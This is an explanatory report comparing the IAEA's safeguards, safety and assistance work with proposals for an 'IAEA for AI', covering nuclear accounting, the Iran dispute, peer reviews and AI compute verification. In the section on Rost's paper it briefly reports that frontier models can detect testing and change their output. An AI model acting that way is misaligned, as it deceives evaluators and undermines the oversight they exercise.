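# Safeguards, safety and assistance: what calls for an "IAEA for AI" ask for

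## The IAEA's several jobs and the two meanings of "safeguards"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957. It checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, issues safety standards for reactors and other nuclear sites, and helps poorer countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation. Since 2023, company heads, UN officials and scholars have called for a similar agency for artificial intelligence. People who want an "IAEA for AI" may have different bodies in mind. Some may want inspectors whom a government may not turn away, some may want experts who visit only when a government asks and can only give advice, and others may want an agency that gives computing power and training to countries that have little of either.

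Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the creation of the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, cautions against simple analogies of this kind. The agency's founding supports her account that the nuclear regime ended up with the instruments states were willing to accept, which were not always the most watertight.

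### From a bank of uranium to a Statute

The idea of nuclear safeguards is older than the IAEA. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, traces the first public proposal to November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to exchange basic scientific literature on atomic energy once acceptable and reciprocal safeguards were in place. Eight years later, US President Dwight D. Eisenhower (1953), in his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the UN General Assembly, proposed that the nuclear powers hand over part of their uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would store and guard the material and, more importantly, find uses for it in agriculture, medicine and electricity supply. People now invoke the IAEA for its inspectors, but Eisenhower counted it a "great virtue" of his plan that governments could begin without the quarrels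 that any scheme of world-wide inspection would provoke.

*Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, cites a May 1954 note in which the US Secretary of State told the Soviet foreign minister that Washington did not intend the proposal as a measure to control atomic weapons. According to Röhrlich, Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology and slow the spread of the bomb, but also to make nuclear development legitimate despite its risks and to draw public attention away from the atom's military uses.

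Inspection was added during the negotiations. The Soviet Union objected that every power reactor produces weapons-grade plutonium as a by-product, so an agency that spread reactors would also spread the means of making bombs. At first it opposed any such agency unless states also prohibited atomic weapons. The negotiators settled on what Bechhoefer and Stein describe as a middle course, allowing peaceful use with safeguards to deter new weapons programmes. Eight states produced a draft in August 1955, and twelve states produced a second in April 1956. A conference of 82 states then met in autumn 1956 and spent about half its debates on safeguards. India led the opposition, protesting that the right to dispose of the plutonium from states' reactors would give the agency perpetual power over their economic life. Under the compromise, a state could keep as much plutonium as it could use for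 research or in reactors it already had or was building, provided the material stayed under safeguards. The conference approved the text unanimously, seventy states signed it on 26 October 1956, and the Statute of the IAEA (1956) entered into force on 29 July 1957.

### The Statute's list of functions

Article II of the IAEA Statute gives the agency two objectives. The agency is to speed up and expand atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity" in all countries, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help to further a military purpose. Bechhoefer and Stein called these the positive and negative functions and thought the combination unusual for an international organisation. An agency that must both promote a technology and control its military use is now said to have a dual mandate. In *Can a dual mandate be a model*, Law and Ho (2023) look to the IAEA's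 dual mandate for lessons on AI.

The negative function is narrower than people often assume, because it covers only assistance that the agency gives, requests, supervises or controls. A state that built a bomb with its own uranium and engineers would not have misused any of that assistance.

Article III.A lists seven powers. The first four concern assistance: supporting research and acting as a go-between for states that want to trade services or equipment; providing materials; spreading scientific information; and training experts. The fifth is to run safeguards, the sixth is to set safety standards, and the seventh is to acquire the plant and equipment the agency needs for its other work.

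Article III's clauses on safeguards and on safety have nearly the same structure. Under both, the agency applies its rules to operations it assists, and to others only at the request of the parties to an agreement between states or of a single state that volunteers its own nuclear activities. Thailand suggested the provision for single states at the 1956 conference. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union supported the idea, but according to Bechhoefer and Stein they gave no sign that they would put their own programmes under the system. Article III therefore makes safeguards no more compulsory than safety rules. That difference arose later, from treaties in which states agreed in advance to accept safeguards.

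Joining the agency commits a state to neither. As Bechhoefer and Stein stress, a government does not submit to safeguards by ratifying the Statute; it has to sign a further agreement, which at first was usually the contract for a project the agency was to assist. Article III.D also obliges the agency to respect states' sovereign rights, subject to the Statute and the terms of those agreements.

### Safety among the safeguards

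Article XII, titled "Agency safeguards", sets out the agency's rights once such an agreement exists. These rights are broader than the title suggests to a modern reader. The agency may examine a reactor's design and, in deciding whether to approve it, may consider only whether the reactor would further a military purpose, whether it meets health and safety standards, and whether inspectors could apply safeguards to it effectively. The agency may also require "the observance of any health and safety measures prescribed by the Agency". It may require operating records and progress reports, and it has control over the chemical processing of used fuel, the stage at which diversion (moving material to a forbidden use) is easiest.

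The agency may also send inspectors, who have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded material or equipment. They determine whether the state has kept its promise about military use and whether it has followed the prescribed health and safety measures.

The penalties make no distinction either. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, the body of member states that directs the agency's work. The Board calls on the state to comply and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board may cut off assistance and call for the return of materials. On the plain wording, a neglected radiation measure at an assisted reactor could be reported to the Security Council through the same process as missing plutonium.

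Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American side in the negotiations, read the article this way. Their summary of the "Agency safeguards" has six entries, and the second is the observance of health and safety measures. A few pages later, they write as if the safeguard system and the health and safety system were separate, so usage was loose even among people close to the drafting. People who treat the two functions as one today can cite the founding document.

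The merger applied only to projects that the agency assisted and to arrangements whose parties had asked for safeguards, and even there only "to the extent relevant". The agency never received a general power to police reactor safety around the world. It was also unclear which rights were relevant in which cases. In May 1959 the Director General was still proposing principles for deciding this in the IAEA's *The Safeguards* (1959), a restricted memorandum to the Board.

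The IAEA later handled safeguards and safety separately. According to an IAEA article, between 1964 and 1971 the agency launched two comprehensive safeguards systems and, as a separate project, started work on a comprehensive set of nuclear safety standards.

### The agency today

The IAEA now has separate departments for safeguards, for nuclear safety and security, and for technical cooperation, the agency's name for much of its assistance work, but it presents the three functions together in public. When Director General Rafael Grossi opened the agency's General Conference in September 2026, he praised cancer specialists who train oncologists in Africa, safety experts on the front lines in Ukraine and the "silent work" of the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026).

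The IAEA budgets separately for the jobs that speeches group together. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts total resources for 2026 at €759 million. The regular budget, which comes almost entirely from member states' dues, is €442.1 million. Another €129.1 million is for technical cooperation projects. The remaining €187.6 million or so has no regular funding, so the agency has to look for donors. The following figures are in millions of euros and leave out capital investment.

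| Programme | Regular budget | Donations sought | Technical cooperation projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification (safeguards) | 171.4 | 40.2 | 0 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 61.3 | 34.1 |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Nuclear techniques for development and environment | 48.5 | 23.8 | 75.0 |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 22.9 | 19.3 |
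| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 436.1 | 159.4 | 129.1 |

Verification takes 39 per cent of the operating budget funded by dues. Assistance depends far more on voluntary contributions. The €31.1 million for technical cooperation pays for managing the programme, while the projects draw mainly on a Technical Cooperation Fund to which states choose to contribute. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that negotiates jointly with China, reports that the fund's target for 2027 is €98 million and that voluntary contributions of all kinds made up 34.7 per cent of the agency's €708.2 million revenue in 2025.

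Member states weigh the agency's functions differently. The Group of 77 describes promotion, safety and safeguards as equally important pillars and wants the regular budget to reflect this. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) supports all three but singles out safeguards as work that the agency is legally obliged to do and must have the money for. Both statements concern a draft budget for 2027 that again has no increase for inflation.

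Members' dues are uncertain. The United States and China account for 45 per cent of the annual budget and have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 Grossi warned that the agency could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts unpaid regular contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025. Donations are an imperfect substitute. Nuclear-news warns that a state that pays for a chosen programme may gain disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities.

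The safety department also handles nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material and sites against theft and sabotage. Safeguards, by contrast, exist because the state itself might cheat. Donations fund most of the security work. In 2026 it gets €7.3 million from the regular budget, and the agency has to raise another €43.0 million elsewhere. Excluding security, the regular budget for safety is about €35 million, roughly a fifth of the sum for verification. This report leaves security aside because the comparison with AI mainly concerns safeguards, safety and assistance.

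### One word, two meanings

Under nuclear safeguards, an inspector counts the fuel at a reactor and compares the count with the state's own records to find out whether any is missing. AI companies use the word "safeguards" differently, for measures such as training a chatbot to refuse requests for a nerve gas recipe.

Nuclear safeguards are checks on a government carried out by outsiders. An AI company's "safeguards" restrain a product and the people who use it, and the company usually designs them itself and can change them. They include filters, access limits, monitoring and training that make a model harder to misuse or less likely to misbehave, and "model protections" is a clearer name for them. A company can have excellent model protections even if no outside body can verify what it does with its chips, and it can have poor ones under strict inspection. A minister who calls for "international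 safeguards on AI" may mean common rules on what chatbots must refuse, or inspectors in data centres.

Proposals for an AI agency also differ in how far outsiders may go and who lets them in, and three terms help to describe this:

- Intrusiveness is how much an outside body may see, where, at what notice, and against whose wishes.
- Standing consent is agreement that a state gives once, by treaty, to inspections that it cannot then lawfully refuse one by one.
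- Consent by invitation is agreement that a state gives separately for each review and may withhold.

The IAEA Statute allows both forms of consent. A state that signs a project agreement under Article XI gives standing consent to the inspections described in Article XII. Its officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. A state that has built a reactor without the agency's help may ask the agency to apply its safety standards there, but the Statute gives the agency no right to visit unless the state asks.

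## Safeguards: checking that a state keeps its promise

Nuclear safeguards check whether a state has diverted material that it promised to keep in peaceful use. A reactor passes if all its fuel is in place and fails if a few fuel rods are missing, however well or badly it is run. To check this, inspectors need a promise by the state, a list of the material it covers, and a way to compare the list with what they find.

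### The promise and the declaration

Most states made the promise in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Its non-nuclear-weapon members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards. Each state and the agency set out the procedures in a separate agreement, known as a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

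Under the IAEA Statute, safeguards applied mainly to activities that the agency itself assisted. A comprehensive agreement instead covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, including uranium it mined and processed itself. Full safeguards begin only once the material is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they don't cover mines and ore mills. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency.

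The agreement's "exclusive purpose" is to verify that no material goes to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Article XII of the Statute also let inspectors check health and safety measures, but INFCIRC/153 leaves that task out. It mentions a plant's safety procedures only to require that visiting inspectors follow them.

The state first sends the agency a report on all its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agency uses this report to draw up a single inventory. The state also describes the design of each plant, and the agency uses the design to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure whatever enters and leaves. The state then reports every change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, and keeps the records behind its reports for at least five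 years. When inspectors arrive, the government has therefore already reported figures that they could find to be false.

### Accounting for the material

INFCIRC/153 makes material accountancy the basic safeguards measure. For each material balance area and each period between two stocktakings, the sum is:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the period with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and has 55 kg left at the end. Then 5 kg is unaccounted for. Measurement error alone could explain the gap, because operators have to measure liquids in tanks, powder in cans and residue stuck in pipes, and each measurement is slightly off. If the errors together come to 1 per cent of the 800 kg, the balance has a standard error of 8 kg. A plant from which nothing had been taken would then show a figure within 8 kg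 of zero in about two periods out of three.

The agency therefore needs a threshold above which it treats the figure as suspicious. To raise a false alarm against an honest plant no more than 5 per cent of the time, it must set the threshold at about 1.65 standard errors, or 13 kg. If exactly 13 kg were missing, the figure would exceed the threshold only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the figure as to raise it. For the agency to miss a loss no more than 5 per cent of the time, the loss must be another 1.65 standard errors larger, for a total of 3.3 standard errors, or about 26 kg.

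The agency counts 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. In this example, enough material for three bombs could leave the plant before accounting reliably detected the loss. A loss of 8 kg would trigger the alarm about one time in four. To detect 8 kg as reliably as 26 kg, the operator would have to measure the plutonium to 0.3 per cent.

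Seals and cameras make up for part of this weakness. Once an inspector has measured a can of plutonium and sealed it, nobody has to measure it again while the seal is intact. The opening and closing stock then use the same figure for that can, so its error cancels out. A camera in a storage hall shows whether anyone moved a container, however imprecise the scales are. INFCIRC/153 calls such containment and surveillance "important complementary measures". But if a camera goes dark or a seal breaks, the agency loses what it calls continuity of knowledge and may have to measure everything again.

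The stated objective of safeguards is "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion "for purposes unknown" also counts, so the agency can conclude that something is wrong without finding a bomb or even a bomb programme.

### Inspections, declared sites and undeclared ones

INFCIRC/153 provides for three kinds of inspection. Ad hoc inspections check the state's first report and any changes since. Routine inspections compare the state's reports with the plant's records, and both with the material itself; inspectors take their own measurements and samples, but normally go only to strategic points agreed in advance. The agency may ask for a special inspection, with access to more places or information, if it considers the state's explanations inadequate.

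The state keeps some control even here. It may object to individual inspectors, and the agency must then propose others, although the Board of Governors can take up repeated refusals. The agency may demand only the minimum information it needs, and it must protect industrial secrets. It must also consult the state before a special inspection. If the state resists, the Board can declare the matter essential and urgent and call on the state to act without delay. North Korea still refused a special inspection in 1993.

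A more basic weakness is that a material balance can only be used to check the figures in it. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities while a comprehensive agreement was in force. According to the IAEA, the discovery of that programme and later events in North Korea showed that the agency must also look for undeclared material and activities. Some of the remedies required new legal authority, and in May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540. States that accept it declare much more, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and workshops that make centrifuge parts. They also give inspectors "complementary access" to such places, usually at 24 hours' notice. The protocol is voluntary, so a state can decline the most intrusive inspections without breaching its treaty obligations.

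The agency draws its conclusion about each state roughly once a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the three streams of information it uses, which are the state's own reports, inspectors' findings, and other sources such as trade data, scientific articles and social media posts. Krawec credits the system's success to comparing these streams. To go undetected, a false declaration has to match the plant's books, the inspectors' samples and whatever outsiders have noticed.

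If the agency cannot reach a reassuring conclusion, the matter goes to the Board. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board may act when the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". This test favours the inspectors because the Board does not have to establish that diversion took place. The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. It may then report the state under the Statute's procedure, but the UN Security Council decides on sanctions and any other form of compulsion.

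### Who has given standing consent

The IAEA published INFCIRC/153 as the basis for agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These states consent to safeguards for as long as they stay in the treaty. A state may leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states and does not oblige them to accept safeguards. Under "voluntary offers", each lists civilian plants that the agency may choose to inspect, and can later remove plants from the list. The IAEA's *Technical Study on Different Modalities of the Application of Safeguards* treats these offers as a separate category. Such inspections may be useful for practice and appearances, but they cannot show that a state has no weapons programme, since all five openly have one.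 India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and safeguards there cover only particular plants and supplies.

People who cite the IAEA as a precedent for inspecting the leading AI powers tend to overlook that the states that accepted comprehensive safeguards were the ones that had given up nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons and accept safeguards only voluntarily. An AI treaty that copied this division would send inspectors to the countries with the least AI development to check.

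### Iran, 2025–2026

Iran's comprehensive agreement has been in force since 1974, but the recent dispute shows that standing consent does not guarantee inspectors access when a state stops cooperating. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the Board, describes the events. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

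The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. He said that a domestic decision did not change Iran's obligations under the treaty (UN News, 2025). In Cairo that September, the two sides agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on its programme. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and verification stopped once more.

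The main loss was the agency's knowledge of Iran's uranium stockpile. The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, and it had verified 432.9 kg of this. Grossi has said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Under its guidelines, the agency should check such material every month. By June 2026 it had not done so for nearly a year, and it could no longer give the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material. The agency could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying, so it asked to inspect the site, but Iran refused.

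Iran's ambassador to the agency made the country's legal case to the Board on 9 September 2026. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, argued that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible" and that the law of treaties allows a state to suspend obligations in such conditions. He pointed out that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors first. He also said that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram", and that the Board therefore had no evidence of a breach.

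The argument about access has some force for bombed enrichment plants in wartime, but less for the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks left untouched. Iran did admit inspectors to its Bushehr power station in early June 2026, a few months after strikes damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. INFCIRC/153 does not require the Board to wait for proof that even a gram of material has been diverted. If it did, a state could protect itself by shutting inspectors out.

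*NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States published by the UK government, says that the Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. It also says that the Board repeatedly put off reporting Iran, for more than a year, to give it time. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. This was the first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

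After the IAEA previously reported Iran to the Security Council, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). According to the same article, the Council is unlikely to act this time because Russia and China oppose the Board's decision and both have a veto. Within about a week, they vetoed a US draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran, although it won 11 votes (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*).

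In November, Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* that Iran would not discuss further monitoring while the United States threatened new attacks. The agency still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025. Inspectors had been due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

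Standing consent mattered because it obliged Iran to give the agency access. Iran's refusal was therefore a violation, and the agency could tell every government exactly what it no longer knew. A state that had merely invited inspectors could have stopped inviting them without breaking any rule. But the agency cannot force a state to admit inspectors, and a finding of non-compliance has only as much effect as the Security Council's members are willing to give it.

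### What an AI agency would count

An AI version of safeguards would need the same starting points: a promise specific enough for a state to break, an object that outsiders can count, and a declaration to test against the count. A pledge to develop AI responsibly would not do, because no inspector could establish that a state had broken it. A state could instead promise not to train models above a certain size. It would declare its data centres and its compute, meaning the chips and processing used to train and run AI models, and inspectors would check the declaration on site. (Several treaty proposals work this way.)

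Krawec's paper goes through 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses and looks for an AI equivalent of each, for model development and for compute. It assesses how hard each tool would be to build, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would want it, and how soon it could start. It covers three of them in detail. The paper takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

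| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High | Needs nobody's consent |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Extra disclosures by AI developers, such as incidents and test results | Medium | Depends on developers' goodwill |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low | Needs a body with the power to demand it |

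The IAEA's open-source database collects news, articles and posts by keyword and refreshes twice a day. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding entries for the countries they follow. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without waiting for any government. System cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results, are already a rough parallel to voluntary reporting.

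These two tools transfer easily because neither depends on measuring fissile material, but they play a supporting role in the nuclear system. An open-source database helps the IAEA because analysts can compare it with a state's binding declaration. Without a declaration, the database is still useful for research, but analysts can't use it to show that anyone has broken a promise. Krawec rates the hardware list lowest for a political reason, although it is the tool closest to safeguards proper. Inspectors could count chips, but no agency has the authority to make a company or a government hand over the list.

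Chips would be easier to count than plutonium. They are separate items to which a manufacturer can give serial numbers, and they do not get stuck in pipes as plutonium does. An inspector with a complete list could in principle account for every chip and detect whether any had gone missing. But a state can misuse chips without moving them. Plutonium has to leave the civilian plant to become a bomb, whereas the same chips in the same building can train a permitted model one week and a forbidden one the next. Inspectors would therefore also need some record of what the chips had been used for, and nuclear inventories offer no precedent for that.

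Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes the objection further. The paper rates six existing governance arrangements against requirements from political theory, and gives IAEA safeguards the top mark for accountability because they rely on physical verification. Inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotope ratios and detect traces of fissile material. Rost argues that AI capabilities cannot be verified in an equivalent way. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a failed attempt does not prove that it is unable to. People who evaluate an AI system may also be less capable than the system, a problem nuclear inspectors do not face. Rost adds that frontier models, unlike nuclear material, can often detect that they are being tested and change their output. On this view, an "IAEA for AI" could have the IAEA's structure but lack the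 measurements it depends on.

The IAEA cannot prove that a state has no secret nuclear programme. Iraq's declared material was under safeguards while its secret programme went on elsewhere, and even the Additional Protocol offers only what the agency calls "credible assurance" that a state is hiding nothing. But nuclear inspectors look for a substance that has known physical properties and leaves traces, and the amount needed for a bomb changes little over the years. AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, so a compute limit that catches every dangerous model today could miss some later.

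The strength of Rost's objection depends on what the state has promised. If it has promised to declare its chips or stay below a limit on training, there is something to count, and the obstacles are getting authority and access and keeping the threshold up to date. If it has promised that its models will lack certain abilities, someone has to test the models and judge the results against a standard, because counting does not help. In the nuclear field, safety reviewers make that kind of judgement.

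## Safety: common standards and reviews by invitation

The safety function is about whether the people in charge of a facility run it so that accidents are unlikely and any accident stays contained. Safety is a matter of degree. A seawall may be high enough for the worst flood in a century but too low for the worst in a thousand years, and someone has to judge which flood the plant should withstand.

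In nuclear safety, the state licenses the plant, inspects it and can shut it down, whereas under safeguards the state is the suspect. International safety work leaves the operator and the national regulator responsible for the plant's safety.

### The standards and when they bind

The IAEA's Safety Standards Series has three levels. The Safety Fundamentals, a short document from 2006, set out ten principles and one objective, to protect people and the environment from the harmful effects of ionising radiation. The Safety Requirements use "shall" to state what a plant or a government must do to follow the principles. More than a hundred Safety Guides recommend ways of meeting the requirements, and these use "should".

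The rules on electricity supply show how the levels fit together. Reactor fuel gives off heat even after shutdown, so pumps have to keep cooling it. One of the ten principles calls for all practical efforts to prevent nuclear accidents and limit their effects. A requirement on reactor design applies this principle to power cuts: the plant must have an emergency supply in case the grid fails. A guide on electrical systems discusses how engineers might arrange the generators, batteries and cables.

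The requirements do not bind most plants, even though they use the word "shall", because the Statute makes them binding mainly on operations that the IAEA assists. Elsewhere, a government may adopt the standards, adapt them or ignore them. They become binding when other laws incorporate them. Many governments have copied them into their licensing rules, and the IAEA's rules on transporting radioactive material bind ships and airlines through the international codes on dangerous goods.

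### The treaties on safety and accidents

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, creates legal obligations covering civilian nuclear power stations on land. Each party must license its plants and keep its regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. If a plant is unsafe and the operator cannot upgrade it, the government must plan to shut it down. These duties are general. According to its preamble, the convention commits the parties to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards, so ratifying it does not turn the IAEA's standards into law.

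Governments enforce the convention mainly by questioning one another. About every three years, each party writes a national report on how it has met its obligations. The other parties read it, send written questions and discuss the answers in confidence at a review meeting in Vienna. A government with a poor record may be embarrassed, but the convention provides for no inspectors or penalties.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require both new and existing plants to aim to prevent long-term contamination of the surrounding land. The parties could not agree on the amendment, and in February 2015 they instead adopted a declaration with similar aims but no legal force.

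Two more treaties date from 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union made no public announcement for two days, and the alarm came from a Swedish power station that had detected the radiation. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must now inform the IAEA and any country at risk "forthwith" if radiation may cross a border in significant amounts. The duty does not cover accidents whose effects stay within the state's own borders.

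The other treaty is the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency. It covers emergency help, such as doctors and radiation monitoring teams, and despite its name has little to do with the IAEA's assistance function. A party that receives a request must reply promptly but may refuse. A country that has an accident does not have to ask for help, and if it does ask, it normally directs the work on its own territory.

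### An OSART mission from request to follow-up

None of these treaties gives the IAEA a right to inspect a power station for safety. Instead, the agency sends peer review missions at the host's request, in which foreign experts visit the plant and make recommendations. The best known are those of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme, which the agency created in 1982, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It sent the first team to South Korea's Kori plant in August 1983. By October 2021, the programme had completed 211 missions at 118 plants in 37 countries, according to the IAEA (2021).

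A mission starts when the state writes to the head of the agency's safety department, 18 to 24 months before it wants the team to come, according to the IAEA's *Preparing for an OSART mission*. About a year before the visit, the team leader spends three days at the plant explaining the method and settling the arrangements. The two sides agree on the scope of the review, which reflects the plant's requests, according to the IAEA's guide to the process. The plant then prepares an information package, and the agency recruits the outside experts.

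The visit takes about three weeks. The experts, most of whom work at plants or regulators in other countries, read procedures, interview staff and watch them at work. They look for gaps between the plant's operations and the IAEA's standards. According to the IAEA, they also consider safety culture, which includes whether a technician who notices a fault feels free to report it.

The team's report contains recommendations, suggestions and good practices that other plants might copy. The plant and its regulator may comment before the agency completes the report and sends it to the state. At first only the agency, the utility and the regulator receive copies. The restriction ends after 90 days unless the host country objects, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, and many hosts publish the report themselves. A database holds the released results from 1991 onwards.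 People in the nuclear industry can request access to it, according to *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which runs the industry's own peer reviews.

About 18 months after the mission, a smaller team returns to see what the plant has done. The IAEA says that by then plants have resolved, or are making satisfactory progress on, over 95 per cent of the issues, as reported in World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. The figure is encouraging, but it is the agency's assessment of its own programme, and it includes issues that are not yet resolved. It also covers only plants whose governments asked for a review, so it leaves out any badly run plant whose government did not ask.

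If the plant has ignored a recommendation, the follow-up team can record that. The agency cannot order repairs, fine the operator or shut down the reactor. It cannot return without another invitation, or publish the report if the host objects. The national regulator usually has powers of this kind and may decide to turn a recommendation into an order.

The agency also reviews regulators, through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). These missions examine whether a regulator has the legal powers, staff and independence to do its job. They too require an invitation, although European Union law obliges member states to invite an international review of their regulatory system at least every ten years. The IAEA has hosted an IRRS mission itself, because it has laboratories and an internal regulator that oversees them. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review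 mission for first time*, one recommendation was to "consider formalising arrangements" to keep that regulator independent, wording that leaves the reviewed body to decide how much to do.

### A safeguarded meltdown and a secret plant

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan off from the grid. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. The operator had prepared the plant for waves of about 6 metres, although it had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres.

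The plant was under full safeguards at the time. Japan had accepted a comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA concluded that all the country's nuclear material had been in peaceful use in 2010. The accident gave no reason to doubt that conclusion. Inspectors had checked the fuel, but assessing the height of the seawall was not part of their job. After the accident, they could not reach the melted fuel to verify it. This made safeguards harder to apply, but it did not mean Japan had broken its promise to use nuclear material peacefully.

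Japan also hosted an IAEA safety review, the 2007 IRRS mission, which recommended that the government clarify how its two nuclear safety bodies divided their work. The IAEA could not require a reform, and Japan replaced both bodies with a single regulator in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. Nobody can show that an earlier reform would have prevented the accident.

North Korea is the opposite case. In November 2010, four months before the Fukushima accident, North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern enrichment plant that outsiders had not known about. They told him it had 2,000 centrifuges and was already working. North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors the year before. The plant may have been safe to work in, but a clean safety record would not have eased concerns that it could be used to make bombs.

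Safeguards and safety work can use the same evidence for different purposes. In 2005, operators at Britain's Sellafield site found that about 83,000 litres of dissolved nuclear fuel had leaked from a broken pipe into a sealed concrete cell. The liquid contained roughly 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 of the IAEA's "significant quantities". A discrepancy in the plant's material accounts had helped alert staff to the leak. The plutonium was still in the building, which was the important fact for safeguards. The main safety concern was that the leak had gone unnoticed for months, and a British court fined the operator £500,000.

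### The monitors at Zaporizhzhia

The IAEA's mission at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine is harder to classify. Russian forces seized the station in March 2022. IAEA experts arrived on 1 September 2022, and the agency has kept a rotating team there since. Safeguards inspectors normally visit a power station and leave, so judged by intrusiveness alone, the mission looks stricter than most safeguards.

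But the team focuses on power lines, cooling water, staffing and damage from the fighting. Counter-IED Report's *IAEA* reproduces agency updates on this work. In September 2025 the team reported hearing shelling. By 3 October the plant had relied on emergency back-up electricity for ten days, and Director General Grossi was discussing proposals with Russia and Ukraine to restore its outside supply. These observations are relevant to the risk of an accident, but none of them could establish whether anyone had diverted uranium. The agency checks for diversion under Ukraine's safeguards agreement, and safeguards staff who travelled with the first team did their own verification.

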